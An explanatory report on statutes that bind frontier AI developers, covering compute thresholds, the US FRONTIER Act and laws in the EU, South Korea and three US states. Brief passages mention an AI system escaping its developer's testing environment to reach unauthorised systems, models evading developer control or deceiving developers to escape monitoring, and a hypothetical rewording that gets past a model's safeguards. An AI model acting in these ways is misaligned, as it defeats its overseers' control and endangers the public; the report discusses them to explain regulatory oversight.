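# Binding safety codes for frontier AI enacted in a single law

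## What a single-law safety code for frontier AI is

A safety code for frontier AI is a single statute that sets the rules for the most capable AI models. It specifies which developers it covers, what they must do, who checks their work, who can order a model stopped, what the penalties are for a breach, and which court settles disputes. The European Union's AI Act has a chapter of this kind. South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws with some of these parts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that six members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, has all of them.

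### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents run on such models, and the same model may draft contracts and search programs for security holes. This definition is too loose for a statute, so legislators have mostly turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a foundation model as one with a broad training data set, a design aimed at generality of output, and the capacity to adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

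In training, a developer feeds a model text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that it predicts the next piece better. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations to run the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustment. Engineers therefore use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

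Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations, slightly below the threshold in the House bill. The bill also counts the operations used in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward).

Compute has a practical advantage over any measure of capability: a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins, because it has to pay for the machines, but learns what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. Training compute also rises with spending, which keeps the number of regulated firms small. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited this as a merit in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), saying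 that the bill leaves start-ups alone and reaches only a handful of companies. But compute is a crude proxy for danger. Better algorithms let a later model match an earlier one that was trained with more compute, and the training figure leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. The bill's drafters evidently saw the first problem, since they direct the regulator to consider algorithmic efficiency whenever it revisits the threshold.

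Legislators single these models out because they fear a kind of harm that US texts call catastrophic risk. The House bill defines this as the risk of mass casualties or vast property damage from a model that helps someone make a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, that acts unsupervised to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a grave crime if a person did it, or that evades the control of its developer or user. Unlike the harm from most products, this harm could begin on the developer's premises, before the developer has sold anything. Erin Houchin, another sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week and reached systems it was not supposed to access. That incident was far smaller than the harm in the definition. The case for a code rests mainly on what people expect of more capable models, with smaller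 incidents as supporting evidence. Anyone who doubts the expectation will find the code burdensome.

### The working parts

A comprehensive code has eight parts. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, fits them into nine sections (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

- Scope: the test that decides which models and developers come under the code, such as a level of training compute, revenue or spending.
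- Duties: what a covered developer must do. The central one is to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Others are a report with each release and prompt notice of any critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model.
- Checking: who looks behind the developer's own account. It may be the regulator's staff, an auditor whom the developer hires, or an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed private body that judges whether safety measures are adequate.
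- Power to halt: an official's authority to suspend or restrict a named model by emergency order.
- Penalties: fines, injunctions and sometimes criminal charges.
- Court review: the route by which a developer contests what the regulator has done.
- Relation to other laws: in a federal country, chiefly preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A ceiling bars stricter state rules; a floor bars only weaker ones.
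- Updating: a procedure for changing thresholds and requirements without a new statute.

Existing texts overlap most in their duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state and international texts and finds four elements in common: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk. Nearly all the texts also include security for model weights. The comparison includes the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that companies made at a summit in 2024. A voluntary pledge and a statute can therefore contain much the same duties and differ in their other parts.

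The argument for a single law is that these parts depend on one another. If no one checks compliance, the public has to trust developers to meet their duties, and a checker who finds something alarming can only report it unless someone has the power to order a halt. The drawback is that all the parts must pass together. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), an analysis of the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, called the draft's prospects uncertain, partly because preemption is so sensitive and partly because the draft covered so much. A legislature that ties safety duties to preemption of state law may enact neither. A faulty definition of scope also does more damage in a single code than in separate laws, because every duty depends on it.

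### Statute, delegated rule and company document

The rules a developer must follow under such a code come from three places. Some are in the statute, and only the legislature can change them. These typically include the duty to have a framework, the maximum fine and which official may halt a model. Others are made by a regulator, using power delegated by the legislature. In the United States, the regulator normally publishes a draft, takes comments from the public, and issues a final text with reasons. The developer writes the remaining rules itself, in its framework.

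The House bill does not set the level of capability at which a model counts as dangerous. It requires a large developer to identify its own risk thresholds and to test each model against them. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, has 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the developer then chooses the thresholds and the tests. The bill makes the framework binding by requiring the developer to "comply with" what it has published, so a developer that breaks a promise in its own framework also violates the statute.

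The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, defends this division of labour by arguing that capabilities and best practice change, so technical standards written into the statute would soon be wrong. But a company that must follow its own framework has an incentive to write a vague one. A compliance audit would not catch this, since an auditor can truthfully certify that a developer followed a weak framework to the letter. To address this problem, the bill has the regulator set minimum requirements and the IVO judge whether the framework itself is good enough.

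Both remedies depend on the regulator, which has to write the minimum requirements and license the verifiers. The complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, matters more here than it would for a statute with detailed technical rules of its own, because if the office is weak, the developer's document is most of what remains.

### Judicial review and the standard of review

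When a regulator refuses a licence or suspends a model, the developer can usually ask a court to review the decision. In judicial review, judges check whether the regulator had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure, looked at the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect the evidence to the result. They do not normally remake the decision themselves. If the regulator failed any of these tests, they commonly set the decision aside, and the regulator may decide again.

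The standard of review is how closely a court examines the regulator's decision. Suppose a regulator suspends a model because its tests show that the model gives useful help with a nerve agent, but the developer's tests show the opposite. Under a deferential standard, the court asks whether the regulator considered the developer's tests and gave sensible reasons for preferring its own. Under the most searching standard, which American lawyers call *de novo* review, the judge hears both sets of experts and decides who is right. Deference is quicker and leaves technical judgement to specialists. Close review protects better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it takes longer and requires a judge trained in law to decide a question of chemistry. Delay matters more than usual here because a developer that releases a new model every few weeks may win its case only after the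 suspended model is obsolete.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a quick hearing inside the government, where the Secretary of Commerce would bear the burden of proof and have to justify the order. The developer could go to court only after that hearing.

### One developer under a code

Suppose a company called Marlow plans a training run that will cross the compute line, which brings it within the code's scope. It publishes a framework in which it promises, among other things, not to release any model that gives real help with a cyberweapon until safeguards block that help. It trains the model, tests it, publishes a release report and puts the model on sale. An IVO with access to Marlow's records repeats some of the tests, finds that a simple rewording of the request gets past the safeguards, and tells the regulator. The regulator orders Marlow to suspend public access. The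 attorney general also seeks a fine, because Marlow's engineers knew of the gap before the release and the company's own framework forbade releasing the model with it. Marlow contests the order, but a court finds the regulator's reasons adequate and leaves the order in place until the repaired safeguard passes a new test. Meanwhile, a state legislature that wants to require its own audit learns from its lawyers that the national code bars states from legislating on that subject. A year later, after seeing the same rewording work at other firms, the regulator adds it to the tests that every framework must include, and Marlow revises its framework.

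### The alternatives, and what "binding" adds

In this report, a rule binds a developer if the developer cannot opt out of it and someone outside the company can go to court when the developer breaks it. The safety policies that leading developers have published since 2023 meet neither condition. The frontier AI framework is the same kind of document, but backed by a statute. Without the statute, a company can soften its policy as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

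Voluntary accords add publicity and a common text. In July 2023, seven companies made commitments to the Biden White House, including security testing before release. The Associated Press's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

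The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is more specific. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and it fills one page. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces much of the wording. Each company commits to monitoring its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensuring that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems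 they identify. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* states that the accord is not legally enforceable. It lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, whose companies had both joined the 2023 commitments, among those who attended but did not sign. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the text provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord therefore has duties and a form of checking, but it covers only those who signed,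 and its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Under the House bill, by contrast, an IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and a developer that denied the IVO access would face a daily fine.

An executive order binds the agencies that the president directs, but it cannot place new duties on a private company unless a statute authorizes it. The order of 2 June 2026, for example, created a framework under which federal agencies may spend up to a month examining the most advanced systems for national security dangers before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers can choose whether to participate. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the White House shortened the period after industry objected. The government kept the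 framework confidential. Nolan described the secrecy in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and on 9 September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Orders are also easy to undo. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) records that Trump revoked several of his predecessor's directives in January 2025. The June 2026 order then revived a review that he had abolished. A statute can bind the company directly, require the regulator to publish its rules, and last until a legislature repeals it.

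Sector-specific rules are already binding, but a single safety code would cover more than they do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Congress has considered separate bills on chatbots, elections, defence and financial scams. A chatbot law applies once a company offers a chatbot, so it does not cover a model that the developer uses only in-house to write software. If the same model is used in a dozen sectors, each sector's regulator sees only one use of it. Sector regulators probably know more than a frontier regulator ever will about harms that arise from a particular use, and the FRONTIER Act would leave state rules on the use and deployment of AI in force.

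Liability after harm is also binding, and unlike a code, it doesn't require anyone to foresee the danger and write it down, because a court judges afterwards whether the developer took reasonable care. But victims have to prove that the model caused their loss, and no company can pay out more than its assets and insurance, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm is enormous. A code imposes duties before harm occurs, and it may also help later plaintiffs, since a published framework records what the developer said it would do. A code can also remove liability, as the House bill would by making a licensed IVO immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

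## How legislatures have adopted, narrowed or dropped such codes

By early December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and three American states had enacted laws that bind the developers of frontier models. Canada's bill had died, California's governor had vetoed the state's first bill, and the British government had not published the bill it promised in 2024. Only the EU's law has all eight parts of a code. Legislators added its chapter on general-purpose models while they were considering the bill, which was originally about something else.

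### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, with rules that depended on how AI was used. A program that ranks job applicants would be subject to heavy duties, a spam filter to almost none, and a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, would be illegal. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single use to sort by. The member states' governments, who legislate through the Council, worked on this gap during 2021 and 2022. They adopted a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's public release, that would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission.

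On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, for a text with separate duties for developers of foundation models. Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text, and in November their talks nearly broke down over these duties. France, Germany and Italy wanted the developers to follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company building such models.

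EU negotiators reached a compromise on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Under the act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers may show that they comply by following a code of practice, which gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they had asked for.

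The European Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans began in February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. As a result, the duties for general-purpose models, which were added late in the legislative process, took effect more than two years before most of the rules in the Commission's original proposal.

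### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korean lawmakers first introduced a general AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD (2026). The bill lapsed when the 21st National Assembly's term expired, Bloomingbit's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly* reports, and members of the next Assembly submitted 19 AI bills. The science and communications committee merged them into one. The committee approved the merged bill unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon, a Seoul law firm.

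A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee still approved the AI bill on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. An acting president then had 15 days to promulgate or veto it, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*. The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

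The contents of South Korea's AI Basic Act help to explain the margin by which it passed. The OECD's summary lists a national AI plan, a national committee and a safety institute, then research money, data infrastructure, industrial clusters and help for small firms, and finally duties on transparency, safety and accountability. Members who cared mainly about industry could therefore vote for it alongside those who cared mainly about safety. Lawmakers also amended the act before it took effect. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) reports that on 30 December 2025 the Assembly passed an amendment that merged nine revision bills, largely to give a legal basis to initiatives the government had announced since the act passed.

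### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that it did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Yearly outside audits would have started in 2026. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

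The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 to 1. Opposition grew over the summer. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counts 165 companies and organisations in the industry's campaign against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress also opposed it. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, but Yann LeCun, also an AI researcher, did not. On 15 August Wiener removed from the bill a planned Frontier Model Division in the state government and the threat of perjury charges. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9.

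Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He then turned to outside experts, who formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047.

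MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state bills, had predicted that state AI legislation in 2025 would focus on broad consumer-protection laws like Colorado's. Those bills stalled, and Colorado delayed its own law. Only a dozen of the 1,102 AI bills that MultiState followed that session, spread across nine states, dealt with frontier AI safety, but these made more progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the three main frontier bills of 2025 converged on transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

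Wiener introduced his second bill, SB 53, in January 2025 with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. He added duties for developers after the expert group reported in June. The Senate gave the expanded bill final approval on 13 September, 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

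Several parts of SB 1047 did not survive:

- Audits. The working group recommended third-party assessment, and in July SB 53 still had yearly audits, though not until 2030. Legislators deleted them shortly before passage, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported.
- Shutdown. The July version required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down. An analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that, unlike SB 1047, it did not oblige them to keep that ability.
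- Liability. Wiener announced this cut himself, ending a message on social media with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.
- Reasonable care. In place of a general duty to take care before release, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it.
- Rulemaking. SB 1047 would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general make rules. Under the final text the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

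The time limit for reporting an incident increased from 72 hours to 15 days. San Francisco Public Press reports that the maximum fine for a catastrophic event fell from $10 million in SB 53's first draft to $1 million. The whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster remained.

These cuts fit the industry's objections better than Newsom's stated one. He had criticised regulating models by size, yet SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test of $500 million for its heavier duties, so it still leaves out the small, specialised models he had worried about. The cuts removed most of the provisions that could have stopped a release, cost a developer a great deal of money or let an outsider check the developer's claims. Transformer concluded that catching a developer in breach of its own promises would now depend almost entirely on an insider choosing to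 speak up.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which restored part of what was missing by outlining a framework for independent auditing of AI systems.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the votes as 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The bill went further than the law California enacted that September. It would have barred developers from releasing unsafe models and fined them up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

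Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties without enough detail. New York governors, unlike California's, can use a procedure called chapter amendment, in which they sign a bill on condition that legislators promptly pass a second one to change it. Hochul first proposed a text almost identical to California's SB 53, and she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

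City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargain between legislators and Governor Hochul. Legislators gave up the ban on unsafe releases and agreed to determine which developers the law covers by their revenue instead of the cost of their computation. That change may matter more than it seems to, because a young company can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model with hardly any revenue, and Chinese developers tend to earn less than American ones. The fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. In return, legislators kept the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, triggered by a reasonable belief that one has occurred, and won a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

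New York's act imposes nearly the same duties as California's SB 53, but it adds a regulator. The sponsors called it the strongest law in the country, while a commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) a week after the signing judged that it went no further in substance than SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, shows that the department may make whatever rules it needs to carry out the act, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. The department has also regulated cybersecurity at banks and insurers for almost a decade. How much difference the regulator makes will depend on the rules it writes.

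### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois law began as a bill on predatory lending. Don Harmon, the state Senate president, filed it in January 2025, and it sat for more than a year, as Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* and the official history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* show. Illinois legislators often keep such bills so that they can replace the text later, because a bill that has already cleared its early stages can move quickly. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate adopted all four and passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

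Illinois copied most of the text of its law from California and New York and added yearly audits by an independent third party, which neither state had required. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but its representative told a Senate committee that aligned state laws could set a national direction. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) also reports the main objection, which came from TechNet, an association of technology executives. TechNet warned that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. This is a drawback of legislating in steps, because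 Illinois created a duty to hire an auditor before anyone had created a system for licensing auditors. The federal bill would create both in the same statute.

Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws together essentially a national framework. A developer that sells across the country will probably have to satisfy all three, though none of them gives an official the power to halt a model.

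### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the third part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. The first two parts would have rewritten the privacy law for companies and created a tribunal for privacy cases. AIDA would have let a minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact" system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, but it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Opposition members objected to combining AIDA with the privacy measures. The Speaker of the House of Commons partly agreed, and ruled in November 2022 that members would vote on AIDA separately at second reading, when they vote on a bill's principle.

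Both votes succeeded in April 2023, and the whole bill went to one committee. That autumn the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed extensive amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems. The committee worked through the bill in order and stalled on the privacy parts. It had not reached AIDA when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended the bill.

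In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the July 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its legislative programme, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but no bill followed. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had delayed legislation in favour of a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single regulator and a comprehensive AI bill, much wider than the one Labour had promised.

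### Other national laws, and the instruments compared

Several other countries passed general AI laws in 2025, but none appears to single out frontier models. Japan's act of May 2025 promotes AI research and use. It calls for companies to cooperate with the government but sets no fines. Italy's law of September 2025 sets national rules that supplement the EU act. Kazakhstan's law of November 2025 and Vietnam's of December 2025 classify AI systems mainly by the risk they pose in use.

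The table compares the instruments by the eight parts of a code. It counts court review only where the act itself provides for it, because developers can turn to the ordinary courts almost everywhere.

| Instrument | Main dates | Status, early December 2026 | Parts of a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposed April 2021; adopted May 2024 | In force, applying in stages until 2028 | All eight |
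| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Scope, duties, government checks, orders to stop or correct a breach, penalties, updating by decree |
| California, SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Scope, duties (including a shutdown capability), outside audits, penalties, updating |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Scope, duties, penalties, relation to other laws, yearly recommendations for updating |
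| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Scope, duties, oversight office, penalties, relation to other laws, updating by rule |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Scope, duties, outside audits, penalties, relation to other laws |
| Canada, AIDA | Introduced June 2022 | Died January 2025 | Scope (mostly for later regulations), duties, checking, power to halt, penalties, updating by regulation |
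| United Kingdom, frontier bill | Promised July 2024 | Not published | None yet |

### One act or many steps

Political scientists use "omnibus" for bills broader than a safety code. In *Hitching a Ride* (2001), a study of omnibus bills in the US Congress, Glen Krutz reserved the term for unusually long bills that cover several policy areas. A safety code has many parts but one subject, so much of the criticism of omnibus bills applies to a code only when its sponsors add other subjects, which they are often tempted to do.

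The House sponsors began with a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, which ran to 269 pages. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a dozen other bills whose text went into it, on subjects including AI education, fraud and liquid cooling for data centres. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has nine sections.

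Supporters of a single act argue that piecemeal laws leave gaps, and American state laws provide evidence for this. California's duties took effect in January 2026, but the country's first compulsory audits will not begin until January 2028, in Illinois. Those audits will check only compliance, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, but it never became law, so for at least a year the realistic alternative to a law with gaps was no law.

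The supporters' other claim, that a legislature seldom gets a chance to act and should use it fully, has good academic backing. Krutz found that congressional leaders use omnibus bills to pass measures that would struggle alone, because members who dislike one item will still vote for a package they need. The EU's experience fits this. An AI bill was already halfway through the EU institutions when ChatGPT made general-purpose models a public concern, and negotiators agreed on a chapter for these models about a year later. A separate proposal would have had to start with the Commission and would probably have taken years. Britain had no such bill under way, and its government has spent more than two years without producing one.

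South Korea's act passed during a constitutional crisis, but the merged text already had unanimous committee support before the crisis began, so the large majority probably owed more to agreement between the parties than to a brief opening. In the American states, legislators had a new chance every year. Wiener failed in 2024 but succeeded in 2025, and Illinois took the next step in 2026. The case for acting while an opportunity lasts is therefore stronger for Congress, which passes few technology laws, than for a state legislature.

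Critics reply that laws written in a hurry make early mistakes hard to correct. Two American law professors debated this in relation to the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Roberta Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), argued that legislators who act after a crisis understand little of what went wrong, and that the difficulty of passing any federal law then makes their errors hard to correct. She wanted such statutes to expire unless Congress renewed them. John Coffee, in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), answered that the public pays attention only after a disaster while the industry lobbies all the time, so an expiry date gives the industry a second chance to fight the law once everyone else has lost interest.

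Experience with AI laws so far supports Coffee's view. Legislatures have found the laws easy enough to change soon after passing them, and more of the changes have relaxed the rules than tightened them. The EU and Colorado postponed major duties, and New York cut its fines by 90% before its law took effect. South Korea's amendment was mostly about institutions, and only California has since strengthened its rules, with the auditing bills of 2026. But there are few cases, and Romano's point about obstacles concerns Congress, which has not yet passed a frontier AI statute that could test it. The June draft would have followed her advice by having its transparency and audit sections expire after three years.

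Michael Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006) distinguishes two ways of combining unrelated measures in a bill, logrolls and riders. In a logroll, groups that each lack a majority combine their measures and trade support, which can leave most of them better off. A rider is an unpopular measure that its sponsor attaches to a popular bill so that members cannot reject it. South Korea's act, which combines industrial support with safety duties, looks like a logroll, and it passed almost unanimously. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that House Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill was closer to a rider. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the budget passed without it. The constitutions of California and Illinois limit each bill to one subject, but Congress has no such rule, so the objection to unrelated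 additions applies mainly to federal bills.

Canada is the clearest example of a combined bill failing as a whole. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) had won its own vote in the House of Commons, but it died because the privacy clauses ahead of it took too long. AIDA had serious faults and might have failed as a separate bill too, but it would not have had to wait for those clauses. Britain is a similar case if the Guardian was right that ministers delayed a frontier AI bill to make room for copyright. Because a second subject caused the trouble in both countries, neither case counts against putting the duties, the checking and the power to halt into one act.

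California's SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with frontier AI, but Governor Newsom vetoed it over its scope. The veto also blocked the bill's audits, whistleblower protections and incident reports, because a California governor can strike out spending items but must otherwise sign or veto a bill as it stands. In New York, Governor Hochul disliked much of the RAISE Act but signed it because she could negotiate changes to the text after it passed. A president can't strike out any part of a bill, even spending, so the sponsors of a federal code have to settle their differences with the White House before the final vote or find the votes to override a veto.

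The states that legislated step by step have so far added the parts that developers could accept. Between 2025 and 2026 they required published frameworks and incident reports, created a supervising office, and mandated audits. None of them has banned unsafe releases or given an official the power to suspend a model. New York's legislature passed such a ban, then gave it up to get the governor's signature. The EU did enact a power to restrict or withdraw a model, as part of a large act whose supporters also wanted many other things. A legislature that regards the power to halt a model as essential has reason to put it in the first bill, where support for other provisions can help it pass, and to leave out copyright, privacy and data-centre cooling.

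## The bills before the US Congress and the fate of state laws

Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. The main attempt at a full code went through three versions: a discussion draft in June 2026, the FRONTIER Act in July, and an outline of a new text in November. The sponsors changed the safety duties between versions, but the fiercest argument was about how much state law a federal code should displace. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

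### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) for comment on 4 June 2026. The first of its four titles held the frontier rules, which combined published frameworks, audits by licensed verifiers, protection for whistleblowers and a three-year bar on state laws about model development. The bill would also have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, with $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

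Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge attacked its bar on state law (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had been a likely ally for the sponsors because he had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

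The draft's breadth also caused a procedural problem, because the House refers a bill to every committee whose subjects it touches. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this one would have gone to as many as eight, so the sponsors broke it up. Eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July. The frontier core became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which its six sponsors introduced on 23 July. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee as well as to Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a single bill reassembled from the pieces.

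The July text is much shorter than the June draft, but it adds a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model by emergency order. It also creates a public register of large developers, adds cyber weapons to the list of catastrophic risks, and gives the regulator's job to a new Under Secretary instead of the Center. Under the draft, a single audit would have checked both whether a developer kept to its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act separates these questions and applies the second only to the largest developers. The definition of a critical safety incident now includes a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, but no longer includes every failure of a model's safeguards.

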